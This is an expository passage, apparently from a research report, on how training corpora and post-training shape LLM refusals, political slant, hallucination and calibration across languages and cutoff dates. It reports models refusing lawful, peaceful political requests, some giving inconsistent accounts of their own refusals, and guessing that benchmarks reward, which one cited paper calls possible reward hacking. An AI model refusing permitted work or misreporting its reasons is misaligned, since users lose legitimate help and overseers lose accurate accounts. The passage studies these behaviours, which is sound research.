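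For refusals, the evidence points more towards post-training. Pan and Xu asked each of their 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, while no foreign model refused more than 2.8%. They made three comparisons to see whether training data could account for the difference:

- **Prompt language.** All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as a censored Chinese corpus would predict. But this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Since a Chinese model can draw on uncensored text when it answers in English, its refusals in English suggest that something other than the corpus is responsible.
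- **Less sensitive topics.** The difference between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 topics that Chinese authorities allow people to discuss. Pan and Xu count this against the corpus explanation, but it is weak evidence. Censors also concentrate their deletions on sensitive topics, so a censored corpus could produce the same pattern.
- **Release date.** ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before August 2023, when new Chinese rules began requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". This fits the idea that regulation causes refusals, but it is only one model.

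Pan and Xu themselves caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues compared each model with itself rather than comparing developers. They wrote requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the percentage of requests that each group of models explicitly refused.

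| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities. It could write such a plan, so a lack of suitable training text probably doesn't explain the refusal.

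Refusals of requests that supported the government also suggest deliberate training rather than an effect of the corpus. The Chinese models refused 23.6% of these requests when the user only wanted to express an opinion, and 53.7% when the user wanted to mobilise other people. A corpus full of praise for the government would not obviously teach a model to refuse to organise a pro-government rally, but a developer worried about any kind of collective action might well train it to do so.

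Liu and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They list three possible causes that their data cannot separate: developers' caution about vague regulations, side effects of safety training on other subjects, and the content of the corpus. They also found no reliable overall difference between Chinese and American models when they compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The estimated difference was 18 percentage points, but it could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they excluded two of the American models.

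American models also refuse unevenly, even in English. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies, one of them Chinese. In March 2026 its researchers used seven English prompts about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the restrictive group, and 14% about the permissive one.

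A shortage of critical text is unlikely to be the reason, because plenty of English writing criticises Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince. It seems more likely that the models associate such criticism with danger, which they could have learned from reports about the laws or from safety training. Consistent with this, the models were more likely to advise against protesting under the restrictive governments, and they often cited legal or physical risk rather than approval of the government.

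The Board does not claim to know the cause. It warns that models' explanations are unreliable. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers criticising Donald Trump and King Charles III. Its findings also come from only ten places, which differ in more than their speech laws. The test does show that people can get these refusals without using a Chinese model or writing in Chinese.

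Refusals and slant can also move in opposite directions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. It counted refusals separately from answers that advanced the official account, such as calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing rose, so counting only refusals would make the newer models look less censored. The trend may not be due to a change in policy, because the generations also differ in size and, in one case, design.

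Yang and colleagues also found that prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, in both foreign and Chinese models. This fits the idea that Chinese-language text carries the slant. Overall, the Chinese models used such framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the foreign ones, depending on which language model judged the answers. That extra slant could come from post-training or from Chinese developers choosing different training text.

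### Telling an absent fact from a suppressed one

More or better training text could help when a model lacks a fact, but would do little when the model has the fact and its answer is suppressed. The form of a refusal offers some clues to its cause. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They sorted refusals into error messages, stock replies that recurred word for word, and refusals that the model composed itself. Error messages and stock replies suggest that a separate filter checks prompts or answers, while composed refusals suggest that the model learned to refuse in post-training.

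The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave stock replies and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about people born in China than about those born elsewhere. These politicians are famous, so it seems unlikely that each developer's corpus contained the least information about those from its own country. But in some refusals that were not stock replies, the model wrote only that it had no information about the person, which may have been true.

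Researchers can rule out a company's server filter as the source of censorship by running a model with public weights on their own computers. Yang and colleagues cite work that tested DeepSeek-R1 this way and found censorship in the model itself. That result doesn't show whether the censorship comes from the model's corpus or its post-training.

Another approach is to change the task so that the model has less reason to refuse. To test whether the four Chinese models could tell criticism from mobilisation, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify requests instead of helping with them. Three completed the task and correctly classified 95% of the plain criticism as involving no mobilisation. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about mobilising people in China, but a refusal on this kind of test does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

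Asking in another language can also reveal that a model has learned something. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in simplified Chinese but not in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Western developers have little reason to post-train the two scripts differently, so the difference more plausibly comes from the text available in each. The models had evidently learned about these topics but failed to produce the facts for some users, even though their developers had not deliberately suppressed them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a program that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese writing with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it tested.

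Omissions are harder to interpret than refusals. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such details. However, only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures had a crime-related detail that enough models mentioned to meet the 80% threshold, and Wenxiaoyan gives short answers in general. Its developer may have trained it to leave these details out, or it may never have learned them.

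The cause of a false answer can also be unclear. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Repeating the question could help explain such an error. A model that has no information about a person will probably produce different false details each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. If it gives the same false account again and again, it more likely learned that account from the corpus or in post-training.

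A more direct test would compare a base model with its post-trained version. If the base model can complete a sentence with the censored fact but the post-trained one will not state it, post-training is the likely cause. Researchers could also adapt the memorisation test from the second study by Waight and colleagues, giving a model the first half of a distinctive sentence from a banned account to see whether it supplies the rest.

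All of these tests are better at detecting suppression than absence. A single correct answer, in any language or task, shows that the model learned the fact, but repeated failure may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt. To establish that a fact is absent, researchers would also need to search the corpus, which they can do only when the developer has made it public.

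## Why can a model match its corpus and still be wrong about the world?

A corpus can mislead a model even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose inspectors test 100 bridges and half fail. Newspapers report every pass but only one failure in ten, because their editors fear the ministry that runs the bridges. The corpus then contains 55 accurate reports, 50 of passes and 5 of failures. Passes make up 91% of the reports but only 50% of the inspectors' results.

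### What the pretraining penalty measures

The pretraining penalty depends only on the text, so it is lowest when the model matches the newspapers' proportions, whatever the inspectors found. A model that gives "passed" a probability of 0.91 whenever a report is about to state a result has an average penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.69 for a model that uses the true share, 0.50. Training would therefore move a model that started at 0.50 toward 0.91.

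A calibration test on fresh articles from the same newspapers would not reveal the problem, because the model would be 91% confident and right 91% of the time. Suppose an evaluator instead picks bridges at random from the inspectors' files and asks about each without naming it. The model is still 91% confident that the bridge passed, but it is right only half the time. Its ECE is 0.41, and its Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The answer "passed" is wrong for all 45 bridges that no newspaper reported.

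Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, makes the same distinction between words and the world. A language model assigns probabilities to the phrases that could follow a prompt, but someone making a decision needs the probability that a patient is in danger or a bridge is unsafe. Even when the model writes out a percentage, that number is not necessarily the probability of the event.

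Of the causes of error that Kalai and colleagues list, the problem with the bridge corpus is closer to distribution shift, in which the questions people ask differ systematically from the training text, than to "garbage in, garbage out", because the corpus contains no garbage. A corpus could also contain the remedy, such as an exiled journalist's account of how many failures the editors suppress. A model might combine that account with the newspaper reports, but doing so lowers the pretraining penalty only to the extent that it helps the model predict other text.

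### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Bhattacharyya, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-dimensional Gaussians from Censored Data*, describe the three cases:

- Data are **missing completely at random** if their absence has nothing to do with the data.
- They are **missing at random** if their absence depends only on data that remain visible. The name is confusing, because the gaps may follow a strict pattern.
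- They are **missing not at random** if their absence depends on the missing values themselves.

Suppose 40 of the bridges are in the capital, where 30 pass, and 60 are in the provinces, where 20 pass. The table gives the expected number of reports under three rules. For the last column, a reader weights the share of passes in each region's reports by the region's number of bridges.

| What newspapers report | Passes | Failures | Passes as a share of reports | Share after weighting |
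|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection in ten, whatever the place or result | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Every inspection in the capital, one in ten in the provinces | 32 | 14 | 70% | 50% |
| Every pass, one failure in ten | 50 | 5 | 91% | 89% |

Under the first rule, the data are missing completely at random. Coverage is thin, so any estimate will be noisy but unbiased. Under the second rule, the data are missing at random. The capital has better bridges and gets more coverage, which inflates the overall share, but the reports from each region still give that region's true share. A reader who knows how many bridges each region has can therefore correct the overall share by weighting the regional shares.

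The third rule makes the data missing not at random. The share of passes is too high within each region (97% in the capital and 83% in the provinces), so weighting hardly helps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give examples of such self-censoring: smokers who do not admit to smoking on insurance applications, and voters who hide their preferences in election surveys.

A gap between languages may resemble the second rule, if writers in a poorly covered language describe good and bad events equally often. A developer could then correct much of the imbalance by giving that language more weight. Censorship resembles the third rule, so collecting the same amount of text from every region will leave most of the error in place.

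### Recovering the truth from a known reporting rate

Data that are missing not at random can still yield the right answer if someone knows the reporting rule. A reader divides each count by the share of such events that newspapers report. The 50 passes stay at 50, because newspapers report them all. The 5 failures become 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50, and the true share of passes is 50%. If *r* is the share of failures that newspapers report:

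true share of passes = reported passes ÷ (reported passes + reported failures ÷ *r*)

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because each reported failure counts as ten. If newspapers had printed four failures instead of five, the estimate would be 56%, and with six it would be 45%. More text reduces this noise. If newspapers never report failures, *r* is zero and the formula gives no answer.

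Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that recovery is possible with much more complex data. They consider many measurements that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a known rule hiding some of them. Their method recovers the averages and correlations as accurately as desired, as long as each pair of measurements is visible together often enough. It works even if some values never appear, because the curve's known shape makes it possible to extrapolate from the visible part, whereas pass and fail results have no such shape.

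It also matters whether a reader can count what is missing. Statisticians call data censored, in a narrower sense than the political one, when they know that a case exists but not its value. They call data truncated when they do not know how many cases are missing. If a public register lists all 100 bridges, a reader knows that 45 results are missing. Without knowing the editors' rule, the reader can still work out that between 50% (if all the missing results are failures) and 95% (if all are passes) of the bridges passed. Without the register, the reader cannot calculate even this range. Training corpora are usually truncated, since nobody has a list of the articles that people decided not to write.

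### When only a range is known

Suppose newspapers in three countries each report that 50 bridges passed and 5 failed. All three countries' newspapers report every pass. In the first country, 5 bridges failed and all were reported. In the second, 50 failed and one in ten was reported. In the third, 100 failed and one in twenty was reported. The true share of passes is 91%, 50% and 33% respectively, but the reports are the same, so no training method can identify from them which country produced the corpus.

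Statisticians say such data do not identify the answer. Dixon states the general principle that no estimator, whatever its algorithm or sample size, can separate two different truths that lead to the same observations. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects studies of medical and social programmes. A treatment can have different average effects in two populations that look identical when researchers see only the people who volunteered.

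The economist Charles Manski developed an approach called partial identification for cases like this. Instead of adding a doubtful assumption to get a single answer, the analyst gives every answer that fits both the data and the assumptions they can defend. If the reporting rate for failures could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1, the formula above gives these limits:

- at *r* = 0.05, the share of passes is 50 ÷ (50 + 100) = 33%;
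- at *r* = 1, it is 50 ÷ (50 + 5) = 91%.

A corpus a hundred times larger, with 5,000 passes and 500 failures, gives the same range. The extra text reduces chance variation in the counts but adds no information about the reporting rate. A model trained on it would reproduce the 91% figure more precisely.

A different kind of evidence can narrow the range. If an engineering firm's private records show that newspapers reported between 8% and 20% of failures, the share of passes must lie between 44% and 67%. Qiu and colleagues find that data not subject to the same selection, or assumptions about the form of the distributions, can make it possible to recover a single answer. One of their examples combines data from a biobank, whose volunteers tend to be healthier and better off than the public, with data on a matching population.

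Even the range of 33% to 91% assumes that newspapers report every pass and invent none. If they also leave out some passes, the result depends on the ratio between the two reporting rates. Someone who needs a single probability can judge how plausible each reporting rate is and take a weighted average. But the answer will still depend on those judgments, however much more text of the same kind arrives.

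### Facts that appear only once

The bridge example so far concerns a proportion, but a corpus can also lack particular facts, such as the date a bridge opened. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a model calibrated to its text will get a predictable share of such facts wrong. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from patterns in the rest of the text.

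Kalai and Vempala make the conditions favourable to the model. Every training document is true, contains at most one arbitrary fact, and comes independently from the same unchanging source. The model writes freely, so no misleading question can throw it off. The argument has three steps:

1. Some future documents from the source will state facts that are not in the corpus. The probability that the next document does so is called the missing mass.
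2. A calibrated model must give statements outside the corpus roughly the same total probability.
3. The model cannot tell which of those statements are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, since a bridge has one opening date and thousands of possible wrong ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on false statements.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain the third step as a choice between two bad strategies. The model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, almost all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few with no basis for choosing the right ones.

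Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. Suppose 20 articles each give the opening date of one bridge. Six bridges appear in two articles each, and eight appear in only one. The estimate is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. This is reasonable because if we set aside one of the 20 articles at random, there is a 40% chance that its date appears in none of the other 19. The next article should have a similar chance of containing a new fact.

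In its simplest form, the theorem gives a lower limit that holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of documents)

With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. Twenty articles are far too few for the limit to be informative, but if 40% of the opening dates in a large corpus appeared only once, a well-calibrated base model would invent about 40% of the dates it produced. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at about this rate, which proves that the limit cannot be much higher in general.

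The theorem does not predict errors about facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries. Models often invent references to books and articles, which the theorem does not predict either, because publishers and authors repeat real references widely. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may explain these inventions.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse, as the miscalibration term implies. Das and Srivastava show that, under the same basic assumptions, even a miscalibrated model will almost certainly hallucinate to some extent if it gives any probability to statements outside its corpus.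 A larger corpus alone does not prevent this.

### Facts that could never be published

The Good–Turing estimate predicts what more text from the same source would add, so it does not count facts that the source will never publish. In the example of the 100 inspections, if each of the 55 reported results appears in at least two articles, then no result appears exactly once and the estimate of missing facts is 0%. This may be a good prediction of the next article, which will probably repeat a known result, but 45 of the 100 results are still missing.

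The estimate therefore reflects thin coverage, in which many facts appear only once, but not complete suppression. It can also improve when coverage becomes more repetitive. If a state news agency adds 20 reprints of articles about bridges already covered twice, the share of opening dates seen once falls from 8 in 20 to 8 in 40, even though the reprints contain nothing new. Developers remove many exact duplicates, but rewritten copies are harder to catch.

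Kalai and Vempala's theorem has the same limitation, because they assume that every fact has some chance of appearing in the text. Das and Srivastava point out that this framework does not define truth separately from the text. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a fact is anything that Wikipedia states, and anything else is a hallucination. By that definition, a model that correctly identified an unreported bridge failure would be hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala note that one could define the facts separately without changing the result. But the missing mass would still measure only what future documents would contain, so the lower limit would not include errors about facts that cannot be published.

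Censorship also undermines the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If newspapers report every pass, a bridge with no report must have failed. A reasoner who knew the editors' rule could infer this from the missing report and avoid errors that are inevitable under the theorem's assumptions. A model that only matched the text would give the same bridge a 91% chance of having passed.

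The questions people ask may add to a model's errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They assume that the questions resemble those in the training text, and expect more errors when they do not. The two may differ because someone worried about a bridge, for example, is probably more likely than a newspaper to ask about one that failed.

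### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of inventing one. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers that outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text. They argue that models still guess after post-training largely because most benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

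"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in each question. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, an error loses nine points.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. To reduce hallucination, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the question came with an offer of half a point for abstaining and nothing for an error, equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the method raised every model's score on the penalty scale, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini. With larger rewards for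 abstaining, equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

Penalties help when a model's confidence is low, but the bridge model is 91% confident. With a threshold of 0.9, it would answer "passed", for an expected gain of 0.09 points per question. On randomly chosen bridges, it would lose an average of four points. If the evaluator compiled the answer key from the same newspapers, the model would gain the expected 0.09 on average, and the penalty would appear to work. Rewarding calibration in training would fail in the same way if the rewards depended on such a key.

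*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument about scoring alongside two competing explanations of hallucination. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward false statements. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. Their position may conflict less with the proof than it seems to, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, and an abstention could count as one.

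*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate the two experimentally. Its design compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is almost equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest replies differ. The paper treats this comparison as a complement to the statistical argument, not a correction. An unreported bridge failure resembles the obscure but real items because the answer exists, but a model that has never seen it should reply that it does not know.

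## Does a model's confidence fall where its data are thin?

Penalties for wrong answers can make a model abstain only if its confidence is lower on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Thin coverage should lower confidence, since a model trained on little text about a subject has little basis for favouring one answer. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing languages, because they know roughly how much text each language has and can ask the same questions in each.

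Most of the questions come from general exams, so the facts are often well covered in English even when the model has seen little text in the language of the question. A model that answers wrongly in Yoruba, a West African language with little text online, may have misread the question or failed to use something it learned in English. These tests therefore measure how models handle languages with little training data more than how they handle poorly covered subjects.

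### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on sample answers in high-resource languages (those with plentiful text). They then tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. Each benchmark has the same 12,000 to 14,000 questions in every language.

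On the 42-language benchmark, the models became more overconfident after tuning in every language examined, including some that the tuning data probably did not contain. In Yoruba, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. One round of tuning raised the average accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma2-2B, across the 42 languages from 33% to 37%, but its average ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.32. ECE rose much less in Llama 3.1-8B, from 0.02 to 0.07.

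Results on the 29-language benchmark were less consistent. Mistral-7B's ECE fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call the accuracy gains marginal or non-existent, which describes Yoruba better than the average.

They also tried label smoothing, which changes the target the model learns to match. In ordinary training, the target gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, so the penalty keeps falling as the model's confidence in that answer approaches certainty. Here, label smoothing spreads 10% of that probability evenly over all the options. With four options, the correct one gets 92.5% and each of the others gets 2.5%, so raising confidence above 92.5% increases the penalty.

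Smoothing reduced the ECE in all 12 combinations of model, tuning data and benchmark, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. For Gemma2-2B, the ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Smoothing required no extra training text in the poorly covered languages. But some of the improvements were tiny, and smoothing discourages extreme confidence on every question, so it can correct a model that is too confident overall without helping it distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

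### Calibration by language group

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models in more than 100 languages. Besides ECE, they measured AUROC, which is how often a model's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

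The table shows results for two models on exam questions that human translators put into 14 languages. LLaMA3's post-training focused on English, while Aya's developers aimed to cover many languages. The averages weight each language equally.

| Model and languages | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, English | 61% | 0.05 | 80% |
| LLaMA3, eight other high-resource languages | 45% | 0.24 | 66% |
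| LLaMA3, six low-resource languages | 36% | 0.23 | 61% |
| Aya, English | 57% | 0.21 | 75% |
| Aya, eight other high-resource languages | 51% | 0.25 | 70% |
| Aya, six low-resource languages | 38% | 0.30 | 65% |

LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English. Among the other languages, the amount of text made little difference to its ECE, although its oddly below-chance score in Chinese affects this comparison. Without Chinese, the high-resource average ECE would be 0.21. In both models, AUROC fell steadily as the amount of text decreased, so confidence was least informative in the languages with the least text.

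Across all the languages, LLaMA3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 36% and an accuracy of 43%, while Aya was overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. In Yoruba, both got about 27% of the questions right, barely better than picking one of the four options at random. LLaMA3's confidence was close to that accuracy. Its ECE there was only 0.08, which means that its average confidence was at most 36%. Aya was still heavily overconfident, with an ECE of 0.30, which puts its average confidence at about 56%.

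Broader pretraining seems to narrow the calibration gap between English and other languages. The gap in expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 for LLaMA3, 0.05 for Qwen2.5, whose corpus covers 29 languages, and under 0.02 for Qwen3, whose corpus covers 119. Qwen3 also had twice as much training text as Qwen2.5, so the number of languages may not be the only reason.

A model's earlier layers may contain some of the missing information about uncertainty. A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in LLaMA3), and evaluators normally read its confidence from the last one. Zhou and colleagues took the answer that the last layer favoured and calculated how much probability each earlier layer would have given it. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 in LLaMA3, and then got worse.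 Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt the model's output to English at the expense of other languages.

Averaging the better-calibrated layers for each language reduced LLaMA3's ECE from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 64% to 73%. For Aya, the ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.11, but the AUROC did not change. The method therefore made Aya less overconfident, but its confidence was no more useful for identifying wrong answers. The method also requires some questions with known answers in each language, which may be hard to find for languages with little text.

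A model that is underconfident on multiple-choice questions can be overconfident when it writes free-form answers. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident on multiple-choice questions. On a set of free-form school mathematics problems, it solved 64% in English but only 18% in Bengali. When Zhou and colleagues took the average probability of the tokens it wrote as its confidence, the ECE was 0.15 in English and 0.69 in Bengali. With so few right answers in Bengali, an ECE that high means the model was extremely overconfident, probably with an average confidence above 80%.

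### Probabilities, percentages and hedges

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages:

- the internal probability of the chosen option;
- how often the model chose the same option in ten attempts;
- the percentage it stated;
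- the hedge it used, such as "I think" or "certainly".

Native speakers put a number on how likely each of the model's hedges made its answer sound, and a program trained on those numbers did the same for new phrases.

Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated attempts, hedges and then stated percentages. Models favoured multiples of five in their percentages, and some stated less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Instruction tuning made the internal measures worse but improved the hedges and percentages, probably because those require a model to follow instructions. An evaluator who looks only at internal probabilities would miss that improvement.

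For free-form answers, internal probabilities were no longer better calibrated than hedges. In a smaller check, their ECE was 0.54, against 0.49 for hedges. Terranova and colleagues explain that token probabilities in such answers mostly reflect how fluent the text is. This might also account for LLaMA3's high confidence in Bengali, since a model can write a predictable sentence that contains a wrong number.

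Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference could have been due to chance. It still varied with language after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. But all seven languages (English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi) have plenty of text, so the study provides little evidence about thin coverage.

Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to confident phrases than speakers of most other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ones to the most doubtful phrases. Even with better internal probabilities, a model that translated its English hedges literally could mislead people who tend to rely on confident answers.

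### A model whose corpus ends in 1930

Comparisons between languages reflect grammar, script and training choices as well as the amount of text. A cutoff date provides a cleaner test, because an evaluator can ask about events that are well documented today but absent from the corpus. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931.

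The developers collected 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and used a program to remove documents with later material. Ordinary chat examples would have taught the model modern facts, so they wrote new ones based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they used modern Claude models to score the model's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour.

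They also trained a modern twin on FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. The comparison measured accuracy, not calibration, so it does not show whether talkie was less confident than its twin about facts that only the twin's corpus contained.

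Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They reported it in bits per byte, which rises as the probability falls. Bits per byte increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

An outside test in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar result, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The average surprisal of talkie's base model was 1.14 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. The post-trained version showed almost the same proportional rise, so post-training had not erased the signal. A modern Llama model's surprisal stayed fairly flat across the decades.

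Rising surprise at later events does not mean that a model knows where its corpus ends. The rise may come partly from unfamiliar names and words, and a model can give a sentence a low probability without expressing more doubt when asked about it. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, as writing that such models are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their own cutoff date by introspection. No standing instruction told the model the date.

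Luo and colleagues also asked talkie about 1,744 events that a modern model could explain. The post-trained version correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of those after it. But the test was for leaked facts and scored an invented account the same as an admission of ignorance, so it doesn't show how often talkie admitted ignorance.

Talkie has also picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which came after its cutoff. The details probably came from misdated documents or from notes that later editors added to old books. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found Talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. Its imitations of nineteenth-century writing tended to sound too modern, perhaps because its corpus contains more text from later years.

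### Modern models and "I do not know"

Larger modern models are better at recognising where their knowledge ends, though not reliably. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four well-known models from 2024 and 2025 on American financial facts tied to specific dates, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They asked each model to choose the right value, usually from four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a guess.

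They defined the end of a model's knowledge as the point where its accuracy had fallen halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance (about 27%). To make sure a right answer reflected knowledge, they excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" before the end of its knowledge | Accuracy on those facts | Chose "I do not know" after it | Accuracy on those facts |
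|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5 claimed to know none of the facts from after its boundary, as a well-calibrated model should. It also denied knowing many earlier facts that it then got right, perhaps because recognising a number among four options is easier than recalling it. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, still claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its boundary, where its accuracy was no better than chance. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of all the facts but chose the right value only 36% or 37% of the time.

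Llama's accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, although its developer gives its cutoff as December 2023. Its rate of claiming knowledge stayed high for events up to early 2023. One possible reason for the early drop in accuracy is that people keep writing about events for years, so a corpus contains relatively little about the last months it covers. If so, coverage became thin before the model's confidence fell. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

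Asking a model for its cutoff date is not a reliable solution. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from models' answers about events, notes that a model may give a cutoff date that is too early and still invent accounts of events that happened long after its training ended. Some models also appear to have several partial cutoffs, perhaps from different stages of training.

### Why one-sided coverage may be harder to notice

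When a model has little data on a subject, its probability can be spread over many answers, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Such disagreement is a warning, as is LLaMA3's low confidence in Yoruba. Post-training can remove these warnings and fluent text can hide them, but there is at least some uncertainty that a better measure could detect.

One-sided coverage can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single answer, as with the restaurant's false opening date of 1890. The model will usually give the same year if asked again, and its earlier layers may favour that year too. Counting how often a topic appears in the corpus could reveal thin coverage but miss that a large body of text repeats one side's account.

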